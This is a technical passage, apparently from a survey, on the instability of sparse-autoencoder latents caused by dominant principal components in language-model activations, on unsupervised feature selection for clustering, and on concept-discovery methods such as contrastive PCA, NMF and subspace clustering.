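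Delisle and Tan trained top-k SAEs on middle-layer activations from five million tokens of Wikipedia text. They usually trained five SAEs per model from different random starts, each with m = 4d latents and at most k = 64 active on a token. To measure a latent's importance, they set it to zero in the reconstruction and recorded how much the language model's prediction loss rose. They counted a latent as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a latent from another run.

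In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. One would expect the opposite, because the model and data should constrain important latents more tightly and so make them easier to find again. Across the models, the fraction of the top 50 with a match fell as the first principal component's share of the variance rose, with a correlation of −0.93.

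PC1 also distorts the usual score for reconstruction, the fraction of variance unexplained. Let v be the direction of PC1 and e = x − x̂ the reconstruction error. The part of e along v is at right angles to the rest, so their squared lengths add up to ‖e‖². Averaging over tokens and dividing by the total variance gives

U = w U₁ + (1 − w) U_rest,

where w is PC1's share of the variance, U is the unexplained fraction of all the variance, U₁ is the unexplained fraction of PC1's variance and U_rest is the unexplained fraction of everything else. The SAEs reproduced PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is negligible and

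U_rest ≈ U / (1 − w).

For Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 accounts for 99.89% of the variance (w = 0.99888), so an SAE that reproduced only PC1 would already explain that much. The actual SAE explains 99.96%, which leaves U = 0.00037. As a share of the variance outside PC1, the unexplained variance is U_rest = 0.00037 / 0.00112, or 33%.

The table gives Delisle and Tan's figures for seven of the models, all in percent.

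| Model | PC1's share of variance | Unexplained, total | Unexplained outside PC1 | Sharing rate, top 50 | Sharing rate, whole dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 0.04 | 33 | 6 | 48 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9 | 0.44 | 14 | 5.5 | 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7 | 0.83 | 26 | 39.5 | 66 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2 | 0.86 | 23 | 6 | 63 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5 | 1.3 | 28 | 4 | 62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6 | 4.7 | 21 | 87 | 58 |
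| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3 | 6.7 | 22 | 92 | 58 |

Judged by total variance, Qwen has the best SAE and Gemma-2-9B the worst. Outside PC1, the order of those two reverses.

Many published dictionaries avoid most of this distortion. In the Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI GPT-2 collections, the median unexplained fraction outside PC1 was 2–5% higher than the total unexplained fraction. In Gemma Scope 2 it was about twice the total. In Qwen Scope it was about 99 times the total, but this fell to about 1.03 times at early and middle layers when Delisle and Tan left out the 0.8% of tokens with extremely long activations. Qwen Scope's builders had also left out such tokens in training.

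### Why top-k sparsity leaves PC1 open to division

One latent pointing along v could reproduce a positive PC1 component by itself, but so could many other combinations. Take any direction u at right angles to v and an angle θ, and define two latents:

d₊ = cos θ v + sin θ u
d₋ = cos θ v − sin θ u

If both latents are active with strength a / (2 cos θ), the u parts cancel and the sum is exactly a v. Top-k sparsity limits only the number of active latents, so using two instead of one adds no penalty if the limit of 64 leaves room for both. Every choice of u and θ is equally good, so different random starts can lead to different choices.

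At θ = 60°, for example, both strengths equal a. If another run used a different u, at right angles to the first, its latents would have a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with these, far below the threshold for a match. Removing one latent of the pair leaves an error of squared length a², as large as if PC1 were missing. Three quarters of this error lies along u, where the original activation had no component. Since a is huge on tokens with massive values, such a latent will seem very important.

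The trained SAEs fit this account. Delisle and Tan found that 38 to 106 latents per model, about 1% of the dictionary, had intermediate alignment to PC1. At most 2.6% of these had a match in another run. Latents that pointed almost exactly along PC1 recurred in every run, but half of the dictionaries had none. In four models, removing only the part of each top latent perpendicular to PC1 caused 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole latent, as we would expect if the damage came from broken cancellation.

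An L1 penalty removes the freedom because it increases with activation strength. The penalty is proportional to a / cos θ for the pair and to a for one aligned latent, so it is smallest at θ = 0. Adding a small L1 penalty to GPT-2's top-k SAEs raised the top-50 sharing rate from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. SAEs with ReLU and an ordinary L1 penalty had rates of 95–100% in all eight models that Delisle and Tan compared.

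However, with the penalty, the number of partly aligned latents in GPT-2 rose from 65 to about 1,300, whereas the two-latent example would suggest that only one would remain. Of these latents, 72% now had a match. The penalty's strength also has to be chosen carefully. In a separate GPT-2 experiment that clipped large gradients during training, the same setting left a median of only 53 latents in use, and the SAEs explained essentially none of the variance outside PC1.

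### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel found that cosine similarity then agreed better with human judgements of word similarity. But standardising treats each coordinate separately, so a direction spread across many correlated coordinates can still dominate.

Whitening also deals with correlated coordinates. It rotates the activations onto their principal components and divides each component by its standard deviation, which gives every direction a variance of 1. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) tried it on SAEs for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The best single latent's accuracy at classifying inputs on 35 tasks rose from 75.7% to 81.2% for ReLU SAEs and from 75.4% to 80.9% for top-k SAEs. A score for removing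 unwanted correlations, such as one between gender and profession, rose from 0.18 to 0.27 for ReLU SAEs but did not change significantly for top-k SAEs.

Whitening reduced explained variance by about four percentage points for both types. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that it may cause the SAE to use some of its capacity on noise, because it gives weak directions the same importance as strong ones. Whitening also removes the differences in variance that PCA relies on, so running PCA on whitened activations to look for a concept would be pointless.

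Dropping the first token reduces PC1's share of the variance far more in some models than in others. The share fell from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 96% to 92% in Pythia-1.4B, and it stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The drop in Llama also depended on the marker that normally opens each text. Without it, PC1 still accounted for 91% of the variance after Delisle and Tan dropped the first token.

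Their remedy is to subtract the PC1 component, (v·x)v, from each centred activation, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the reconstruction. In the models where important latents had been less reproducible than average, this raised the top-50 sharing rate from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. A version that needs less compute keeps the existing SAE and leaves PC1-aligned latents out of the ranking, which gave rates of 77.5–96%.

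The next table compares ways of preparing the activations for a top-k SAE, using Delisle and Tan's results on all tokens. The loss is the language model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces the original activation, so lower is better.

| Preparation | GPT-2: unexplained outside PC1 | GPT-2: loss | Qwen-2.5-7B: unexplained outside PC1 | Qwen-2.5-7B: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 4.114 | 32.3% | 2.505 |
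| Removing PC1 | 13.4% | 4.116 | 20.2% | 2.465 |
| Whitening | 13.4% | 4.136 | 19.6% | 2.465 |
| Scaling each activation to the same length | 13.8% | 4.129 | 47.4% | 2.656 |
| Training without very long activations | 7,687% | 5.320 | 25,329% | 2.866 |

The results in the last row look very poor because the SAE has to reconstruct tokens unlike any in its training data. On ordinary tokens, leaving the long activations out of training slightly improved the GPT-2 result, from 13.6% to 13.4%, but worsened Qwen's from 27.8% to 34.3%.

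Whitening and removing PC1 gave similar results for Qwen, probably because the whitening was only partial. To avoid dividing by tiny numbers, Delisle and Tan added 0.0001 times PC1's variance to every direction's variance before dividing. In Qwen, the average variance of the other directions is only about 0.0000003 times that of PC1, so whitening mainly shrank PC1 and left most other variances far below the 1 that full whitening would give.

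Removing PC1 improved reproducibility but did not make concepts much easier to detect. With 20 latents chosen using labels, average accuracy on four text-classification tasks changed by less than one percentage point in every model. With a single latent, accuracy fell by 0.1 points in Pythia-160M and 0.7 in Gemma-2-2B, the two models in which whitening had produced an average gain of more than five points. The comparison is indirect because the tasks and the amount of training differed, but it suggests that whitening helps mainly by rebalancing the many smaller directions.

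Most of the disagreement between runs remained after removing PC1. The sharing rate across the whole dictionary was then 44% to 68%, and in GPT-2 it had fallen slightly, from 46.6% to 44.3%. PC1 accounts for the instability of the most important latents, but the remaining instability must have other causes, such as too little data to determine each latent.

### When the large direction carries a concept

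For topic and sentiment, discarding PC1 seems safe. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on whole activations for the same four tasks, and removing PC1 changed average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points in every model. Using PC1 alone gave 38–40% accuracy, compared with about 35% for guessing if the classes were equally common.

Removing PC1 weakened predictions of other properties more. In Gemma-2-9B, a linear prediction of a token's position in the text explained 97% of the variance with PC1 and 68% without it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the variance explained by a linear prediction of how surprising the next token would be fell from 55% to 19%. A researcher who removes PC1 could therefore lose much of the signal for concepts related to position or uncertainty.

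The language model itself may also depend on PC1. Replacing each token's PC1 value with the overall average raised Qwen's prediction loss from 2.6 to 8.4, which is why the SAE's output has to include the original component. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same replacement raised the loss from 2.6 to 4.6, but using the average for each token position brought it back to 2.6, so PC1 seems to contribute little beyond a constant for each position. In Qwen, the loss was still 4.4 with position averages, so its PC1 must contribute more than those constants.

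Removing PC1 is riskiest when something other than massive activations makes it large. In the prompts about times and days, PC1 captured the hour, so removing it would have deleted one of the two concepts in the data. Likewise, in the example of two groups that differ on ten features, PC1 separated the groups. In the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 held only 11% of the variance, and removing it lowered the top-50 sharing rate from 96% to 92%.

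Before removing PC1, it is worth checking which tokens have extreme values along it. If they are mostly first tokens and punctuation with very long activations, PC1 probably reflects massive activations. In Pythia-1.4B, the size of the PC1 value had a correlation above 0.999 with the activation's length. There is also little reason to remove more components after PC1. In Pythia-160M, removing PC1 raised the top-50 sharing rate from 4% to 86%, but removing 20 components raised it to only 74%. Each extra component removed could also have contained a concept.

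## Selecting features without labels

If most coordinates are irrelevant to a concept, it makes sense to drop them. Labels would make this easy, but without them the task is circular, because we need the relevant coordinates to find the groups and can't judge which coordinates are relevant until we know the groups.

There are three kinds of methods for selecting features without labels. A filter scores each feature by a property that doesn't depend on the clusters, such as its variance. A wrapper clusters the data with many subsets of features and keeps the subset that gives the best clusters. An embedded method estimates the clusters and the feature weights together, using the current estimate of each to improve the other.

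Wrappers require too much computation as the number of features grows, and Chelly, Houle and colleagues (2026) warn in *Unsupervised Feature Selection Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* that wrappers also tend to overfit. With 4,096 coordinates there are 2^4,096 subsets. Adding one feature at a time, as Zhang and Huang (2024) do in *Unsupervised Variable Selection for Ultrahigh-Dimensional Clustering Analysis*, reduces the number of clusterings to at most about d²/2 for d features, which is still more than 8 million for 4,096 coordinates.

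### Filters

The variance filter keeps the features that vary most. In the earlier example, 1,000 activations of length 4,096 form two equal groups that differ by 2 on ten coordinates, with noise of variance 1. A difference of δ between two equal groups adds δ²/4 to a feature's variance, so the relevant coordinates have variance 2 and the others 1. With 1,000 samples, the measured variance of a noise coordinate has a standard error of about 0.045, and even the largest of the 4,086 should stay below 1.2. The filter therefore selects all ten relevant coordinates. Running PCA on those ten instead of all 4,096 reduces the expected angle between PC1 and the true direction from 34 degrees to about 2.

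The variance filter works only because the noise has the same variance in every coordinate. In LLaMA2-7B, it would rank the two coordinates with massive activations first. Standardising would prevent that, but every variance would then be 1, so the filter could not rank the coordinates.

The Laplacian score uses neighbours instead of variance. It connects each activation to its k nearest neighbours, measured on all features, and gives each connected pair (i, j) a weight sᵢⱼ that falls with distance. The score of feature t is

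Σ sᵢⱼ (xᵢₜ − xⱼₜ)² / Var(feature t),

and low scores are better. The assumption is that neighbours usually belong to the same group, so a relevant feature should differ little between neighbours compared with its overall variance.

In our example, suppose a fraction p of connected pairs belong to the same group and all weights are equal. On a relevant coordinate, the average squared difference is 2 within a group and 6 between groups. Dividing by the variance of 2 gives an average score of 3 − 2p per pair, while a noise coordinate scores about 2. The relevant coordinate scores 1 with perfect neighbours and 2, the same as noise, with random ones (p = 0.5). At p = 0.6 it scores 1.8, which may still stand out because the score averages over thousands of pairs. The Laplacian score can therefore work with neighbour lists that are too poor for clustering, though not with random ones. But when one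 direction dominates the distances, the score will favour the coordinates that carry that direction.

Jin and Wang's IF-PCA selects features by the shape of their distributions and, according to *Influential Feature PCA for high dimensional clustering* (2014), needs no manual tuning. It standardises each feature, then measures the largest gap between the feature's cumulative distribution and a normal one (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). A mixture of groups with different averages isn't normal, so a large gap suggests a relevant feature. IF-PCA then converts each gap to a P-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the feature is irrelevant.

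The cutoff comes from a statistic called Higher Criticism. If every feature were irrelevant, the j-th smallest of d P-values, π₍ⱼ₎, would be close to j/d. In its original form, Higher Criticism measures the departure from this as

√d (j/d − π₍ⱼ₎) / √(π₍ⱼ₎(1 − π₍ⱼ₎)).

Suppose the 41st smallest of 4,096 P-values is 0.001, when by chance it would be near 0.01. The score is then about 18, whereas chance would usually give a score between −2 and 2. IF-PCA uses an adapted version of this score. It keeps the features with the j smallest P-values, where j is the rank at which the score peaks, and runs PCA and then k-means on those features. *Subject clustering by IF-PCA and several recent methods* (2023) also tries selecting features on the standardised data but clustering on the original data, because it is unclear which version of the data is better for clustering.

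IF-PCA does not need equal variances, but it is less sensitive than the variance filter. For two equal groups that differ by 2, the largest gap from a normal distribution is about 0.022. With 1,000 samples, chance produces gaps of around 0.02 even in normal features, so the ten coordinates that the variance filter finds easily would be hard to find with IF-PCA. Coordinates of real activations may also depart from normality for reasons unrelated to any grouping, such as a few extreme tokens.

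### Estimating groups and features together

Multi-cluster feature selection (MCFS) first makes provisional labels and then asks which features predict them. It has three steps:

1. Connect each activation to its nearest neighbours. Let W be the table of connections, D the diagonal table of each activation's number of connections, and L = D − W.
2. Solve Ly = λDy and keep the c solutions y with the smallest λ, where c is the number of groups. These vectors change little between neighbours, so they are nearly constant within well-separated groups and act as soft labels.
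3. Predict each y from the features by linear regression, with a limit on the sum of the absolute coefficients. A feature's score is its largest absolute coefficient in any of the c regressions.

The limit on the coefficients sets many of them to zero and makes the regression less likely to use several features that carry the same information. The variance filter and the Laplacian score can't account for this redundancy because they score features one at a time. But MCFS needs c as an input, and if the neighbour graph is wrong, the regressions will select features that explain the wrong labels.

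Later methods revise the labels and the coefficients together. Li, Sun and Zhang (2024), in *Unsupervised Feature Selection via Nonnegative Orthogonal Constrained Regularized Minimization*, look for a table of soft labels Y and a table of coefficients M that minimise

Tr(YᵀLY) + α‖Y − XM‖₂,₁ + β‖M‖₂,₁ + γ‖M‖²,

where X has one row per activation and ‖·‖₂,₁ adds up the lengths of a table's rows. The first term keeps neighbours' labels similar, and the second makes the labels predictable from the features. In the third term, each row of M belongs to one feature, so the penalty can remove a feature from all the predictions at once. The last term limits overfitting. This only partly resolves the circularity, because L still comes from a neighbour graph built on all the features.

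Sparse k-means, which Witten and Tibshirani introduced in 2010, uses no graph. For a given grouping, let BCSSⱼ be the between-cluster sum of squares of feature j, which is its total squared variation minus its variation within clusters. As *A sparse negative binomial mixture model for clustering RNA-seq count data* (2019) sets out, the method chooses the clusters and the weights to maximise

Σ wⱼ BCSSⱼ, subject to Σ wⱼ² ≤ 1, Σ wⱼ ≤ s and wⱼ ≥ 0.

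Sparse k-means alternates between two steps. It first runs k-means on the weighted features, keeping the weights fixed. It then keeps the clusters fixed and updates the weights. To do this, it subtracts a common amount Δ from each feature's between-cluster sum of squares (BCSSⱼ), sets negative results to zero and scales the rest to give new weights whose squares add up to 1. Δ is the smallest amount that keeps the sum of the weights within the limit s, so a smaller s removes more features.

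An example with six texts and four features shows how this can correct a bad start. Texts D, E and F have a concept that A, B and C lack, but only feature 1 reflects it.

| Text | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

With equal weights, k-means can settle on {A, B} and {C, D, E, F}, because C resembles the second group on features 2 to 4. This wrong grouping has a higher total BCSS than the correct one (7.9 against 6.3). Its BCSS values for features 1 to 4 are 3, 0.75, 2.08 and 2.08. Setting s = 1.2 gives Δ ≈ 1.97 and weights of 0.99, 0, 0.11 and 0.11. C's weighted squared distance is now 0.84 to the centre of {A, B} and 2.34 to the centre of its current group, so C joins A and B, which makes the grouping correct. The new BCSS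 values are 6, 0, 0.17 and 0.17, and the next step gives feature 1 almost all of the weight.

With four features and s = 2, the limit on the sum has no effect. The weights become 0.70, 0.18, 0.49 and 0.49, and C is still closer to its current group (2.23 against 4.30). The procedure then stops with the wrong groups and weights that fit them.

So the result can depend on s, which the analyst has to choose without labels. Witten and Tibshirani shuffle each column independently, which destroys any grouping, and choose the s for which the real data score highest relative to the shuffled data, a comparison called the gap statistic. They also assume that the analyst knows the number of clusters, as *Simultaneous Estimation of Number of Clusters and Feature Sparsity* (2019) points out.

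The starting groups matter even more when there are many features and few activations. Zhang and Huang proved that if the relevant share of features goes to zero as d grows, the groups from k-means no longer depend on the true averages. They describe the result as random, but their formulas suggest that k-means will keep whatever groups it started with. Each activation is included in its own cluster's average, which shifts that average towards it. With noise of variance 1 and clusters of n₁ and n₂ activations, this gives the activation's current cluster an advantage of d(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) in squared distance. With ten activations per cluster and 1,000 features, the advantage is 200. Ten relevant features whose averages differ by 2 between clusters contribute only 40, so an activation in the wrong cluster will usually stay there. With 500 activations per cluster and 4,096 features, the advantage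 is only about 16, so k-means can move misplaced activations to the right cluster.

A few labels can give clustering a better starting point. *Semi-supervised clustering methods* (2013) describes *supervised sparse clustering*, which first clusters on the features most strongly associated with a known outcome, then updates the feature weights and clusters as before. The outcome doesn't have to be the grouping itself, so a rough indicator of the concept might be enough.

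### Measured gains and failures

In *Variable Selection for Clustering and Classification*, Andrews and McNicholas (2013) compared three selection methods with clustering on all features. Their method, VSCC, clusters once on all features, then prioritizes features that vary little within those clusters and skips those too correlated with features already chosen. The table gives the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is 1 for perfect agreement with the true groups and averages 0 for random groupings.

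| Data | Features | All features | VSCC | clustvarsel | selvarclust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crabs | 5 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Italian wines | 13 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Swiss banknotes | 6 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Coffee | 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.37 |

Selection helped in most cases, but on the coffee data two of the methods found too many groups and turned a perfect result into a poor one. VSCC kept the perfect result using only two features, caffeine and fat content. These data sets are tiny compared with sets of activations, and the circularity had more effect in larger simulations. In simulations with four well-separated groups and a third of the features noise, increasing the number of features from 45 to 150 lowered VSCC's score from 0.99 to 0.57 and the score for clustering on all features from 0.79 to 0.23. Andrews and McNicholas explain that the initial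 clustering increasingly found only one group, which left VSCC with nothing to base its selection on.

Zhang and Huang tested much longer vectors, each with 16,383 gene measurements, from 801 patients across five types of tumour. Their method adds features one at a time, clusters on the chosen features and measures the fit on all features. It reached an ARI of 0.976 to 0.994 with eight to ten genes, and sparse k-means reached 0.980 with 63. The method clustvarsel, which measures the fit on the chosen features only, scored 0.037. It tended to select genes with only a few distinct values, which form neat clusters of no biological interest. Zhang and Huang give no result for clustering on all the genes, so the size of the gain from selecting features is unclear.

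Their method also chose mostly different genes when it used a different clustering algorithm, but the results were almost equally good. We should expect this when many features are redundant. A selected set can therefore recover a concept even if other sets also encode it.

Xing, Wan and colleagues (2025) designed *GOLFS* to improve the provisional labels by also using how well each data point can be reconstructed from the others. They tested it on 200 simulated points in five groups, where ten of the 1,000 features were relevant. On average, four of MCFS's top ten features were relevant, and k-means on its selections scored 0.057 on normalised mutual information, a measure of agreement with the true groups. K-means on all the features scored higher, at 0.105. GOLFS averaged 8.8 relevant features in its top ten, and k-means on its selections scored 0.384.

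These results overstate how well the selection methods work without labels, because Xing and colleagues tuned each one for the best clustering performance, which requires the true labels. Finding the relevant features also mattered less than expected. NDFS, a related method, had only 2.2 of them in its top ten but scored 0.378, almost the same as GOLFS. On 200 BBC news reports, with 2,057 words as features, GOLFS raised the score from 0.186 to 0.427. Four of its five clusters each contained a single topic, but the fifth mixed all five topics and held 120 of the 200 reports.

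Chelly and colleagues ran a broader comparison on 23 data sets and included random selection as a baseline. Their method, LIDFS, treats each feature as a point whose coordinates are its values on all n inputs. It then estimates the local intrinsic dimension around that point from the distances r₁, …, rₖ to its k nearest features:

LID = −k / (ln(r₁/rₖ) + … + ln(rₖ/rₖ)).

Distances of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 give a LID of about 1.5, whereas distances of 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 4.9 and 5 give about 24. LIDFS ranks features with low LID first, except that features close to one already chosen go to the end of the ranking. A feature of independent noise is about equally far from all the others, so it gets a high LID and a low rank. But a relevant feature that resembles no other would also get a high LID and a low rank, so LIDFS could miss a concept that only one coordinate carries.

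With a random forest classifier trained on the selected features, LIDFS was the only method significantly more accurate than random selection, and three recent methods did worse than random. For clustering, no method differed significantly from LIDFS. LLSRFS had the best average rank in three of the four clustering comparisons, although it was one of the three methods that did worse than random in classification. Several of LIDFS's competitors had received the true number of classes. A published improvement over another selection method may therefore mean little unless the comparison included random selection.

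### How many relevant features, and how strong

Random selection can do well when information about a concept is spread over many features, because almost any large subset then contains some of it. Selecting features by a criterion helps most when that information is concentrated in a few strong features.

For the variance filter, we can estimate how few and how strong. A relevant feature has an excess variance of δ²/4. The measured variance of a noise feature has a standard deviation of about √(2/n), and the largest of d such errors is about √(2 ln d) standard deviations. The excess is larger than this when

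n > 64 ln d / δ⁴.

The number of features enters only through its logarithm, but halving the separation requires 16 times as many samples.

PCA on all features needs the signal's variance s to exceed √(d/n). If q features are relevant, s = qδ²/4, so PCA needs

n > 16d / (q²δ⁴).

The filter therefore needs fewer samples than PCA if q is below about ½√(d / ln d), which is 11 when d = 4,096. The next table shows the effect of spreading the same concept over more coordinates while keeping the groups 4 noise standard deviations apart along the direction that separates them (s = 4).

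| Relevant coordinates | Separation on each | Samples for the filter | Samples for PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 33 | 256 |
| 16 | 1 | 530 | 256 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 8,500 | 256 |
| 256 | 0.25 | 136,000 | 256 |
| 4,096 | 0.0625 | 35 million | 256 |

These are the points where each method starts to work, and PCA needs several times more samples to estimate a direction accurately. The comparison also assumes equal, independent noise, but it still shows why neither method is always better.

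More general theoretical results also show that selection can overcome a large d when few features are relevant. *Minimax Theory for High-dimensional Gaussian Mixtures with Sparse Mean Separation* (Azizyan, Singh and Wasserman, 2013) studies two groups with identical, isotropic Gaussian noise. It shows that if only a few features separate the groups, the number of samples needed depends on the number of relevant features and the distance between the group means, and that a simple procedure achieves this. *Phase Transitions for High Dimensional Clustering and Related Problems* (Jin, Ke and Wang, 2015) examines the tradeoff between the rarity and strength of relevant features, and shows that if they are too rare and too weak, no method can recover the groups.

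### Concepts spread over every coordinate

The last row of the table matters most for the residual stream, where a concept's direction can involve every coordinate. If the groups are 4 standard deviations apart along a direction spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, the separation on each coordinate is 4/√4,096, or 0.0625 standard deviations. The best cut on one coordinate would sort only 51% of activations correctly, compared with 98% for the best cut along the full direction.

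Labels would make the problem easier but would not remove it. Comparing the two groups' averages one coordinate at a time would need about 17,000 labelled activations to detect differences above chance. The variance filter would need 35 million unlabelled activations, and it would work only if the noise variance were the same on every coordinate to within 0.1%.

Selecting coordinates can only discard part of this concept, because all of them are equally relevant to it. Keeping k coordinates reduces the separation from 4 to 4√(k/4,096), whichever ones we keep. If we keep 10% of them, the separation is about 1.3 and the best possible accuracy is 74%. If we keep half, the separation is 2.8 and the best possible accuracy is 92%.

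PCA combines the coordinates instead. With 1,000 activations, the first principal component would be about 53 degrees from the true direction, close enough to sort 89% of new activations correctly. With 10,000, the angle would be about 20 degrees and the accuracy 97%. Chelly and colleagues likewise expect extracted features to outperform an equal number of selected ones wherever combining features is acceptable. Selection makes more sense for MLP neurons or the latents of a sparse autoencoder, which can be meaningful individually.

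### Contrastive PCA

PCA finds the spread-out concept only if nothing else varies more. Here the concept's direction has a variance of 5 (1 from noise and 4 from the concept), and a direction related to position or topic could easily have a variance of 1,000. Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis*, remove such variation with a second, background data set that shares the unwanted variation but lacks the structure of interest. If C_X and C_Y are the covariance matrices of the target and background data, the method finds the direction v of length 1 that maximises

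vᵀC_X v − α vᵀC_Y v.

Contrastive PCA finds directions that maximize the variance in the target data minus α times the variance in the background data. With α = 0, it is ordinary PCA on the target data. As α grows, the chosen directions have less variance in the background.

Suppose the unwanted direction has a variance of 1,000 in the target and 990 in the background, while the concept's direction has 5 and 1. With α = 1, the differences are 10 and 4, so the unwanted direction still ranks first. With α = 1.1, they are −89 and 3.9, so the concept's direction ranks first. Since the right α isn't known in advance, Abid and colleagues compute results for 40 values between 0.1 and 1,000, group the similar ones and show the analyst one plot from each group.

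In one experiment, the dataset consisted of handwritten zeros and ones on top of photographs of grass. The first two components of ordinary PCA reflected the grass and barely separated the digits. Contrastive PCA, with other grass photographs as the background and α = 2, separated the zeros and ones into two clusters. Photographs of bikes or sky worked about as well, so the background only has to vary in a similar way to the grass. In another experiment, protein measurements from mice that had received shock therapy showed no clear groups under ordinary PCA. With untreated mice as the background, contrastive PCA separated most of the mice with Down syndrome from those without it.

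For activations, an analyst looking for types of deception might use deceptive texts as the target and honest texts on the same topics as the background. This requires no labels for the types of deception, but someone must still decide which texts belong in each set. If the background also contains the concept, the method will cancel it too.

The background also has to be large. A sample of 1,000 background activations of length 4,096 has zero variance in at least 3,097 directions because it has too few points. With a large α, the method would favour these directions whether or not they contain a concept. When Abid and colleagues analysed leukaemia cells with 32,738 gene measurements each, they first kept only the 500 genes with the highest ratio of variance to mean, so their 1,985 background cells outnumbered the remaining genes. For activations, reducing to principal components would be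 safer than selecting coordinates.

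## How clustering and factorisation methods reduce activations before finding concepts

Methods built to find concepts in activations keep directions based on how much activations vary along them, how well they fit groups in the data, or how strongly they affect the network's output. The last criterion uses the network as a substitute for labels, on the assumption that it responds to the concepts that matter.

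Most of these methods started with image classifiers. A layer of such a network produces one activation for each patch of the image, much as a language model produces one for each token. In the networks discussed here, d is between 512 and 2,048.

### Clustering image segments and words

Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues introduced ACE in 2019. It cuts images of one class into segments of similar pixels, passes each segment through the network separately and groups the resulting activations with k-means. Each cluster is a candidate concept, such as the tyres of police vans. In *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)*, Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2022) criticise the segmentation because it doesn't depend on the network. ACE also resizes and pads each segment, which produces images unlike the network's normal inputs. It uses several rules of thumb to discard segments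 and clusters, but these only remove data points, so irrelevant features remain.

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) clustered BERT's activations for words in context by repeatedly merging the closest groups. People then labelled the clusters. The clustering used all 768 coordinates without reducing them first, so the rogue dimensions that Timkey and van Schijndel had found in BERT could distort the distances. Merging groups this way is also slow, since 100,000 words have about five billion pairwise distances. The more recent *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* uses learned codes to avoid comparing all pairs.

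### Factorising the activations

A cluster can represent only one concept per activation, but a patch may show both stripes and grass. CRAFT, which Fel, Picard and colleagues introduced in 2023, allows for this by writing each activation as a sum of concept vectors. Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, express this as choosing U and C to minimise

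‖A − UC‖².

A has one row for each of N activations, C has one row for each of K concept vectors, and U contains the strength of each concept in each activation. If K is less than d, this is a projection.

Schrodi and colleagues point out that several discovery methods solve this problem under different constraints. K-means requires each row of U to have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. PCA requires the concept vectors to be perpendicular. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which CRAFT uses, allows no negative numbers in U or C. A sparse autoencoder limits how many strengths can be active at once.

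Suppose three neurons give (2, 2, 0) for a patch with stripes, (0, 1, 1) for one with grass and (2, 3, 1) for one with both. With K = 2, NMF finds the vectors (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), up to their scale, and describes the third patch as two parts stripes and one part grass. K-means with two clusters would group the third patch with the striped one and lose the information that it also contains grass. PCA can't return these two vectors because they are not perpendicular.

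NMF requires non-negative activations. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, could not use it on EfficientNet, an image classifier whose activations can be negative. Activations in a language model's residual stream can also be negative.

Doumanoglou and colleagues also compared different numbers of components, which few studies have done. They ran PCA and NMF on the last convolutional layer of ResNet18, where d = 512, and matched each resulting direction to one of 1,197 labelled concepts. PCA matched 64 different concepts with 384 components, 65 with 448 and 63 with all 512. NMF matched 175 with 384 components and 194 with 448. The layer's 512 individual neurons matched 204.

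PCA with all 512 components only rotates the activations and loses no information, yet its directions matched fewer than a third as many concepts as the neurons did. The lower count must therefore come from PCA's axes, which mix concepts that individual neurons partly separate.

However, the smallest number of components in this comparison was three quarters of d, so it didn't test a reduction from thousands of coordinates to 50.

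### Finding subspaces and subsets of neurons

Vielhaben and colleagues cluster first and reduce afterwards, so that each concept can have its own subspace. Their method, sparse subspace clustering, writes each activation as a weighted sum of as few other activations as possible. Two activations are similar if one has a large weight in the sum for the other. Spectral clustering then groups the activations by this similarity.

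Subspace clustering can group activations that are far apart. For example, the points (1, 0) and (5, 0) are 4 apart but lie on the same line through the origin. The point (0, 1) is only 1.4 from (1, 0) but lies on a different line. K-means would tend to group (1, 0) with (0, 1), whereas subspace clustering groups it with (5, 0). This suits a concept whose strength varies greatly between inputs.

After discarding outliers and forming the clusters, Vielhaben and colleagues run PCA within each cluster and keep as many components as the cluster's estimated intrinsic dimension. This can keep a direction that has little variance overall if it varies enough within one cluster.

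They compared which parts of images these subspaces and single PCA directions picked out. For pictures of basketball, the subspaces corresponded to shirts, heads, the ball and the gym, while no PCA direction picked out the ball. PCA did better on pictures of golden retrievers, which look more alike, though two of its directions picked out the nose.

One test compared the methods by removing their concepts from images, most important first, and measuring how quickly a classifier's accuracy fell. It fell faster with subspace clustering than with ACE or PCA. But the methods differ in how they form groups as well as in how many dimensions each concept has, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reducing the dimensions. Most of the experiments also fixed the number of concepts at five.

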